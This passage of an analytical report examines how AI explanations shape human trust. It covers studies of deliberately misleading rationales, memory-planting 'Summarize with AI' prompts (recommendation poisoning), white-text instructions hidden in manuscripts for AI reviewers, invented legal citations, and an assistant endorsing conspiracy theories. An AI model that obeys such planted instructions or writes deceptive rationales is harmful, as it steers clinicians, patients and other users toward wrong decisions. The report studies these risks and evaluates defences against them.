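Free text also gives an attacker more ways to mislead than a list of features does. A list has a fixed format, and an auditor can test it by changing a feature and seeing whether the decision changes. In free text, the attacker can combine statistics, references, analogies and reassurance differently for each patient. Fan and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations, describing them as fixed templates.

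### The trust miscalibration gap

The attacker Fan and colleagues describe controls the rationale but not the question or the answer, so he can't create an error and can only make an existing one harder to notice. A supplier who wanted to sell more fenofibrate would have to wait for the system to recommend it by mistake or find another way to influence the recommendation.

They measure the attack's success by the trust miscalibration gap:

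$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

Here $T$ is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user $u$ reports on question $q$ after reading an explanation. The attacker's explanation is $e_A$, written in style $s$, the benign explanation is $e_B$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. If trust averages 5.0 for the attacker's explanation and 4.5 for the benign one, the gap is +0.5.

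In the experiment, the attacker's explanations always defended wrong answers and the benign explanations always defended right ones. Readers who could tell them apart would trust the attacker's explanations much less, producing a large negative gap. A gap of zero means readers trusted both equally.

The 205 participants came from a US university and an online labour market. Each rated 40 answers to questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded those that another model rated least trustworthy. After each rating, participants chose the main reason for it.

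| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Trust, answer wrong | Trust, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 |

According to the abstract, users reported nearly identical trust in both kinds of explanation, but this is true only of the first row. The overall gap in the last row, calculated from the published averages and counts, is about −0.37, which matches a regression elsewhere in the paper. Participants as a whole could tell right answers from wrong ones, though not well. The positive gap described in the paper appears in some subgroups but not in the whole sample.

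The rows sort ratings partly by their outcome. Participants chose a reason after seeing the answer, and the option that counts as prior knowledge reads "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation". That is an odd choice for someone who has just recognised that the answer is wrong. She might instead choose the option about the explanation, meaning that it failed to convince her. The second row therefore doesn't show that people would be safer if they drew on their own knowledge.

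### Difficulty, field and style

The gap varied widely with the question.

| Questions | Trust, answer wrong | Trust, answer right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
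| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

(The right-answer figures for medium and hard questions are calculated from the published regression.) Physical sciences and engineering showed no significant difference.

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to a persuasive explanation when they can't check it. This would explain why people trusted right and wrong answers equally, but not why they trusted wrong answers more. A simpler possibility is that the wrong options on hard questions were more tempting than the right ones, since test writers design wrong options to be tempting. The published margins of error account for repeated ratings by the same person but not for the choice of questions, so another set of hard questions might not produce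 the reversal.

The result for medicine is worrying because wrong answers can do the most harm there. The paper attributes the differences between fields to the kind of thinking involved, with attacks succeeding in "fact-driven" fields and failing where people can scrutinise an argument. But history is as full of facts as biology, and the participants may have known more about politics than about physiology. If so, a clinician would be harder to mislead than these participants about lipids, but perhaps not about contract law.

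In nearly every field, people trusted explanations that cited sources or statistics more than those that cited nothing. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. The most trusted explanations therefore looked like ordinary expert writing, so watching for pushy language would not help a clinician spot the misleading ones. However, these comparisons seem to combine right and wrong answers. A style that raises trust in both equally makes the system more persuasive but does not make its errors harder to tell from its correct answers.

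The paper's ranking of style combinations is much less reliable. The researchers varied four aspects of each explanation, which gives 126 combinations with an average of about 60 ratings each, only about 15 of which concerned right answers. With so few ratings, the best and worst combinations would look very different even if style had no effect.

Fan and colleagues also consider people most vulnerable if they are younger, less educated or more trusting of AI at the outset. The gap between trust in wrong answers and trust in right ones was −0.19 among people without a bachelor's degree and −0.56 among those with one, which supports the claim about education. The evidence on initial trust points the other way. People who started with strong trust in AI rated their trust at 4.61 for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones, a gap of −1.17, which was about three times the overall gap. By the paper's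 own measure, they were among the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. They count as vulnerable only if vulnerability is measured by trust in wrong answers, which was 0.18 points above average in this group.

Trust fell slowly, by about 0.2 points over the survey's 40 questions. The paper reports a much steeper fall, from 4.1 to nearly 2.0, as participants "detected" more attacks in a row. It counts any rating of 1 to 3 on a wrong answer as a detection, so a participant with ten detections in a row has just given ten low ratings. Her next rating would probably be low whether or not the attacks had changed her mind.

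### What the trust ratings can show

Participants in this experiment never made a decision. The paper defines $T$ as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but its sample question has participants rate their trust in the explanation. These can differ, since a clinician might find the case for fenofibrate well argued and still prescribe atorvastatin. The ratings therefore do not measure $a_w$, the rate at which people adopt wrong answers, and a gap near zero could mean a lot of harm or very little.

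The simulated system also answered only ten of 40 four-option questions correctly, which is no better than guessing and far worse than any system people would use. Participants who noticed this may have lowered all their ratings, which would shrink the gap. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond in a hospital, where they would see a few manipulated rationales among hundreds of sound ones and have less reason for suspicion.

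To keep participants' attention, the survey displayed a warning whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. This precaution is sensible in most surveys, but here it discouraged participants from searching for the answer, the most obvious defence against a misleading rationale.

The most serious problem is that the two conditions differ in whether the answer is right, but barely in intent. The researchers used the same templates to write persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers. They did not include wrong answers with ordinary explanations, which are not written to persuade. Kim's participants rated ordinary explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically, so 4.59 and 4.53 may be close for reasons unrelated to an attack.

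A better experiment would give three groups of clinicians the same wrong answers, mixed in with mostly right ones. One group would see no reasons, another would see the system's ordinary reasons, and the third would see reasons written to mislead. The difference in $a_w$ between the last two groups would measure the harm due to manipulation. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

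### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

An earlier experiment did include wrong answers without reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw only a label, "true" or "false". The others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a language model that was already old when the paper appeared. Everyone received some honest verdicts and some deceptive ones.

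The average ratings after the verdict, calculated from the published regression, were as follows.

| Headline | Honest label | Honest label and explanation | Deceptive label | Deceptive label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Deceptive labels caused most of the effect, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation moved each rating by a further 0.25 in the wrong direction. (The paper's larger figures of 0.32 and 0.72 are interaction terms, which also reflect the effects of explanations in the other conditions.) People who saw only deceptive labels still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, while people who also saw the explanations believed the false headlines more.

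The benefit of honest explanations was smaller, at 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones. If belief is treated like accuracy in the break-even formula, explanations are worth showing only if the system is right more than about 69% of the time. This rough figure is higher than the 44% and 58% estimated from the experiments with accidental errors.

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.94 points on true headlines and 0.68 on false ones, compared with 0.54 and 0.39. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, but the result doesn't show that lies are easier to argue for than truths. Most people start out leaning the right way, so an honest explanation usually tells them what they already think, and their ratings have little room to move. The researchers also did not include this comparison in their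 preregistered analysis.

In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia statements. Deceptive labels again had a large effect, but adding explanations made no statistically significant difference. The abstract describes only the experiment with headlines. People may rely more on reasons when a claim is newsworthy and unfamiliar, or the added effect found with headlines may depend on the particular ones used, of which there were only 28.

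### Valid arguments with false premises

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be true if the explanation is. For example, "Fenofibrate lowers triglycerides, so it is the best drug for preventing another heart attack" is invalid, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the true statement before it. "Any drug that lowers triglycerides prevents heart attacks, and fenofibrate lowers triglycerides, so it prevents heart attacks" is valid, but the trials don't support its first statement.

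Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when they were invalid, with ratings about 0.23 points lower than for valid ones (p = 0.02). An invalid explanation may therefore have added little to the effect of the deceptive label. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the text describes this analysis as covering only ratings with explanations, while the table includes all 11,780 ratings, with or without explanations.

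The researchers take this as a reason to teach people logic. Such training would help against careless attackers, but a careful one can give a valid argument for a false conclusion. That argument must have at least one false premise, which a reader needs outside information to find. Logic would help a clinician reject the first argument for fenofibrate, but she would have to know the trials to reject the second.

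The experiment offers little support for relying on more reflective readers. Participants who did better on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so the explanation itself could have made them feel more knowledgeable.

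### Medical students and misleading explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, correct AI explanations or misleading ones while answering 25 exam-style questions about clinical cases. The students had not yet begun their main hospital training. The misleading explanations matched the correct ones in length and format, and often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026).

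Accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Solan also reports how often a wrong answer was the one the misleading explanation promoted. Combining these figures gives the share of all answers in each category.

| Shown | Right option | Promoted wrong option | Another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 23% | 54% |
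| Misleading explanation | 9% | 64% | 27% |

The misleading explanations more than tripled how often students chose the promoted option. On the questions where the explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students who saw them chose that option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices, the harm from misleading explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones. The harm is clear, but it is strange that correct explanations didn't help. Students followed the misleading explanations about two thirds of the time, so they were willing to take advice. Yet those who saw a correct explanation picked the right option no more often than they picked one particular wrong option. If both kinds of explanation had argued equally openly for an answer, the correct ones should have raised accuracy a great deal. Perhaps the correct explanations described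 the relevant medicine without making clear which option it supported. In that case, the two kinds of explanation differed in explicitness as well as correctness, and the result is weak evidence about how students respond to correct and misleading advice.

The students' starting accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would produce if the questions had five options. Students who know almost nothing about a question have no correct belief for a misleading explanation to overturn, and no knowledge to test it against. This trial therefore shows how an attacker could steer people who are guessing. Patients of an experienced clinician face a different risk, that the clinician will abandon a correctly chosen drug.

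The trial also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial about the study, describes the control group as having no AI assistance. Some students in the misleading group might have chosen the promoted option even if the system had named it without giving reasons, just as many of Danry's participants followed labels given without explanations.

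On a three-point scale, students' average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. The second group therefore could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to look up. All these figures come from a version of the article that the journal had not yet edited, and may change.

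### Defences

Fan and colleagues propose several defences but acknowledge that they tested none of them. One is to check every figure and citation in a rationale against a source and label each as verified or not. This would catch an invented trial but might miss the sample explanation in their paper, which defends a wrong answer about how the body keeps food out of the airway during swallowing. According to the answer, the epiglottis, a flap in the throat, moves upwards, when in fact it folds down. The explanation cites a real physiology textbook and is right that the epiglottis protects the airway. A check of those two points would find nothing wrong, and a "verified" label might make the answer more convincing. To be useful, the check has to establish that the source supports the answer, which is much harder to automate.

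Some experiments have tested showing people the evidence behind an answer, though not against deliberate attacks. In Kim's experiment, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, but most participants never opened a link. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports an experiment in which 46 physicians saw a model's answers with the source passages it cited. The researchers did not warn them that some answers or citations were wrong, and left out questions with more than five passages to limit the reading. As the title indicates, displaying the passages did not prevent false reliance.

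Another proposal is to track provenance, a record of where a text came from and whether anyone has changed it since. This would expose software that rewrites a rationale between the model and the screen. It could require no effort from the clinician, because the program could refuse to display altered text. It would not help if the attacker had changed the model itself or the instructions that shape its explanations, because the record would then correctly show that the system wrote the misleading rationale.

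A hospital could also test explanation templates before using them, by showing staff the same right and wrong answers in each format and comparing how often they accept each. Fan and colleagues suggest a related trial comparing fixed templates with free text. They favour step-by-step reasons with stated uncertainty and little freedom in the wording. But in their own results, people trusted neutral, expert-sounding explanations most, so a template that makes every rationale sound like that could help an attacker unless the stated uncertainty is accurate.

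Simple warnings seem to do little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on medical students in a randomised trial and found that it did not work. Asking readers questions instead of giving them conclusions is more promising. Danry and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which questions from an AI system helped people notice logically flawed statements more than explanations from a system that was always right. They add that an attacker could use leading questions too.

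| Defence | Main weakness | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking figures and citations | True statements can support a wrong answer | Not the automatic labels; links and source passages only, without a deliberate attack |
| Provenance records | Do not reveal a tampered model or template | No trial described here |
| Testing explanation templates | An attacker may replace the template afterwards | Proposed, not tried as a safeguard |
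| General warnings | Do not say which answer is wrong | Yes, without success |
| Questions instead of conclusions | The questions can mislead | Yes, on flawed statements, not on an attacker's rationales |

Researchers have tried some defences on people, but not against an attacker who knew about them. An attacker who expects a citation check will cite real sources, and one who expects readers to check the logic will put the error in a premise. A convincing test would have a team write rationales to get past a defence, then measure how often clinicians accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones.

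## Observations of systems in use

Companies try to make AI assistants favour them by planting instructions in the assistants' memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic and had found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The researchers counted attempts and did not identify anyone who made a different decision because of one.

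### Recommendation poisoning

Many assistants have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. In the practice that Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning, a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it stores that instruction as if it were the visitor's own preference.

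Suppose a drug supplier puts such a button on a page about cholesterol and the clinician clicks it. When she asks about her lipid patient weeks later, the assistant receives the stored line along with her question, and the line may tip its answer towards fenofibrate. As with the planted referral letter, the assistant can give only true reasons and never mention the supplier. The recommendation looks ordinary to her, and she has probably forgotten the button.

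Microsoft's report does not show how often this works. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Most of the prompts printed in the report ask the assistant to treat a website as a trusted source, which is milder than telling it to recommend a product. But the count covers only links that passed through email, so it may miss many such buttons on web pages.

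The companies were all real businesses rather than hackers. Some of the tools for making the buttons are free, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers. A marketing department may see little difference between using such buttons and trying to rank higher in a search engine, so the practice could spread among firms that would never break into a computer.

Microsoft advises users who find a recommendation suspicious to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. The hint tests described earlier suggest that this is a weak check, because models often leave a planted influence out of their explanations. Microsoft also gives better advice, which is to open the list of saved memories and delete anything unfamiliar. The clinician can also repeat the question with memory switched off, just as she could run the case without the referral letter.

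### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other scientists review it, and some of them ask a language model to help. In June 2025, it emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions to such models in their manuscripts. One had written the instruction in white text on a white page, so that a program would read it but a person would not see it.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten demanded a positive review, three asked the reviewer to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three had a longer outline that also listed the strengths a reviewer should praise. These three are the most relevant to rationales because they supply reasons as well as a verdict. An editor would find specific praise in the resulting review, which usually suggests that the reviewer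 has read the paper carefully.

The simple instructions may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that demanded a positive review with no negatives. The model listed negatives anyway, and its review was already very favourable without the instruction, so the test could not show any effect. But well-crafted hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews in experiments by Collu and colleagues, which are described in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on attacks of this kind. That paper also describes a detector that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page and flags any mismatch as a sign of hidden content.

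Like Microsoft's count, the list of 18 manuscripts only counts attempts. It doesn't show that any reviewer gave one of the manuscripts to a model, or that an editor accepted a paper as a result.

### Invented citations in court

Court records show people acting on false reasons, though usually through error rather than manipulation. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), a public database, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

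*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In nearly all of them, someone had acted on the AI's output, typically by filing it with a court. In October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

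The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better models and tools, but some of the decline probably reflects the time it takes to find cases. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin apparently found about 230 of those after 2025 ended. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

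In a few cases the invented material reached a judge's ruling. The Supreme Court of Georgia describes one in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft the briefs opposing her request, and also drafted the trial judge's order denying it. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor later acknowledged including the AI-generated citations in the briefs and the draft order without independently verifying them.

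The judge's order was dated 12 September 2025. At a hearing in March 2026, the justices questioned the prosecutor about the citations. She said she didn't believe the citations had been in the version she submitted, but the justices pointed out that her briefs cited the same cases. In May the justices cancelled the order, told the trial judge to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before them for six months.

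The justices did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial. The case shows that a court adopted false reasons, but not that those reasons changed the result. The trial judge might have refused her request on other grounds, or might have decided before seeing the draft, in which case the invented citations only explained a decision the judge had already made.

Other errors in Georgia have arisen the same way, because judges there, as elsewhere, sometimes sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), an appeals court cancelled a divorce-case order that relied on non-existent decisions. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) discusses another order, which the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. According to an entry by Charlotin, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on invented authorities.

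### Why nobody checked

A legal citation is one of the easiest parts of a rationale to check. It refers to a public record that exists independently of the AI system, so a reader can search for the case and quickly discover a false citation without first judging the argument. Checking whether a real case supports the point takes longer because somebody has to read the decision.

Even the first check takes some effort, and some lawyers skipped it or left it to the software. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. According to Charlotin's summary, the lawyers used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. When the court questioned at least six non-existent cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

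A later case in the same court shows that several rounds of review can fail if the reviewer is always an AI system. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. After he repeated the mistake in further filings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case without a trial.

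Some lawyers may also have assumed that products made for legal research were safe. These products usually retrieve real documents before answering, but a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found invented or wrong material in 17–33% of their answers. Vaquill AI found such products in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 American entries that involve a lawyer and name the tool.

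A Korean judge told the Korea JoongAng Daily that courts could once trust the precedents in a brief but now have to confirm that each one is real. In the past, a lawyer usually had to invent a case deliberately, at risk to his career, so a citation was good evidence that the case existed. Language models can produce citations in the same format without anyone having looked up a case. Readers still find citations reassuring, although they are now weaker evidence.

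Experience does not remove the risk of being misled. A retired federal judge was deciding which documents the parties to a California insurance dispute had to exchange. In his order, filed in the Central District of California (2025), he found that about nine of the 27 citations in one ten-page brief were wrong in some way and that at least two of the authorities did not exist. Law360 reports that the research misled him at first, even though, unlike many participants in the experiments, he was an expert reading about his own field.

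*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records. These tools should catch invented cases, but a real case that does not support the argument will pass a simple search. The Georgia justices found several such citations in Payne's case. If courts adopt the tools widely, invented cases could become less common and misused real ones could make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

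### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half the clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reviews the record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician can ignore a yellow alert but must open a red one before continuing. Each response includes a reason for the colour and an action to consider.

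Independent physicians, who did not know the patients' identities, then looked for errors in the records. Readers can also use the published figures to estimate how common each type of error was in the two groups.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided | Estimated rate without the tool | Estimated rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
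| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These are large effects for a tool in everyday use, but it is less certain that patients did better. The physicians judged written records, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to complete those records. If a clinician asked about allergies but only wrote down the answer after an alert, the record would improve without any change in care. Better record-keeping seems most likely to explain the drop in history-taking errors, which was the largest reduction, but it would not easily explain fewer inappropriate prescriptions.

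In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Most patients in both groups had improved, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda, which built the tool with a software supplier, and seven worked for OpenAI, which makes the model. Both organisations had an interest in a good result, and using independent physicians to rate the records only partly addresses that concern. Korom and colleagues report that language models rating the same visits found larger benefits than the physicians did, for example a 22% reduction in treatment errors instead of 13%, so an evaluation that relied only on AI judges would have exaggerated the tool's value.

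Part of the benefit came from how Penda introduced the tool. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff found many cases in which clinicians ignored correct, useful advice. The later version ran automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. In terms of the decision-accuracy formula, Penda seems to have raised $a_c$, the rate at which clinicians adopt right answers, without relying on a more persuasive rationale.

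The tool also lets the clinician form her own view first, since it comments on what she has already written. During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. Clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert, and the alert rate would fall either way.

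The study compares the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show what the written reasons added to the coloured alerts. Its overall error rates also don't show how clinicians responded when an alert was wrong. Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but these reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the advice.

### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

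Most people who consult an AI assistant have neither the supervision that Penda's clinicians had nor a tool designed for their job. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

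An automated system rated conversations with Claude, and severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its wording unchanged.

These rates measure potential harm, because the researchers saw only single conversations and usually could not tell what a user did afterwards. They did find some evidence that users acted. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, commonly saying that the words did not feel like their own. Others adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

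Sharma and colleagues also don't measure overreliance in the sense used here, since a conversation rarely shows whether the advice was right. They accept that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself. Someone who lets Claude choose between two phone contracts, for example, may be using her time sensibly.

Automated rating is particularly difficult for rare events. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has a severe problem, and the rating system catches every one but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In 1.5 million conversations, it would flag about 1,500 real cases and about 1,500 false ones. The measured rate would be twice the true rate, even though the system misclassified only about 0.1% of conversations. The system could also miss cases, which would make the measured rate too low. People can check a sample, but privacy rules limit which conversations they may read,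 and they may be unsure whether a user was handing over a decision or asking for a draft.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Participants in Park's and Palod's studies could have been told afterwards which answers were wrong, but a person who asks whether her partner is "toxic" and gets a confident yes may never learn whether that answer was wrong. Her approval could still influence how developers train the next model.

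In the same set of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. The models changed during that time, but the people who sent ratings and the subjects they raised may have changed too.

### Errors and attacks that leave no record

Observing systems in real use reveals failures that experimenters might not think of. None of the experiments described earlier included a judge who signs a lawyer's draft, a button that plants an instruction weeks before the user asks a question, or a clinic where staff ignore good advice until someone redesigns the alerts. In real use, mistakes also have real consequences, and people have months to become careful or careless.

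Unlike the Penda study, however, most of these observations lack a comparison group. Charlotin's database has none, so it cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, or whether lawyers who read the system's reasons make more mistakes than those who see only a list of cases. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases known at the time as a tiny fraction of American litigation, but adds that the danger lies in the ones courts fail to detect.

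Changes in detection can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose 800 filings in one quarter contain invented cases and courts notice 50% of them, so the database gains 400 entries. A year later, only 600 filings contain them, but courts check more carefully and notice 75%, so the database gains 450. The problem appears to have grown when it has shrunk by 25%.

Courts are also unusually good at noticing errors. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation, the records are public, and a judge must explain the ruling in writing. A patient who receives fenofibrate because of a planted instruction has no opponent checking the prescription. The drug is real, the reasons given for it are true but incomplete, and if he has another heart attack, his doctors will probably attribute it to arterial disease. Successful manipulation of this kind would leave no complaints to count, so the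 lack of documented victims in Microsoft's report is weak evidence that there were none.

A hospital could plant errors to estimate part of what its clinicians miss. It could tell them that some records they review will belong to fictional patients, then give 50 of those patients a wrong recommendation with plausible reasons. If the clinicians catch 20 of the 50 and report 30 wrong recommendations for real patients over the same period, the real total is probably nearer 30/0.4, or 75. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. An attacker would try to make errors harder to notice, so the true number could be higher if manipulation caused them.

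## What law and official guidance require

The main rules in the EU and the United States set standards for the system's answer, for the reasons given with it and, less often, for the person who reads them. None of them requires a hospital to plant errors and count how many its clinicians catch. The rules serve both people such as clinicians, who read an explanation before making a decision and may follow bad advice because of it, and people such as rejected loan applicants, who read one afterwards to decide whether to contest the decision. Most legal duties to explain serve the second group, but most of the experiments described so far studied the first.

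### The EU AI Act

Most of the detailed duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing credit or screening job applicants. Others are products, or parts of products, that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assistant that helps someone choose a phone normally falls into neither group.

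Article 15 deals mainly with a system's answers. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its outputs, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause errors. The article sets no threshold and doesn't specify which accuracy figure to report. In the example of ten drug cases, a provider could report either 80% or 50%, depending on the wordings it tested.

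Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks by unauthorised third parties on a system's outputs. A rationale is arguably an output, so the article would cover an attack in which software rewrites the rationale between the model and the screen. If a drug supplier pays the provider to change the system's instructions, however, the change is authorised. Article 5 may then apply, because it bans purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Authorities enforce this ban afterwards, and a system does not have to pass a test for it before sale.

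Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A hospital would therefore learn the system's accuracy, $p$, but not the gain and loss from showing the rationale, which it also needs to work out the break-even point.

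Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address the right problem, but the failed warning in Kıyak and colleagues' trial suggests that making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. A provider could comply by adding such a warning and a training module, without checking whether overseers reject more wrong answers as a result.

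Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers base on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower could use this right, but the lipid patient probably could not, since medical devices come under the product-safety route instead.

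### Dates and standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26. For Annex III systems, including those that assess credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

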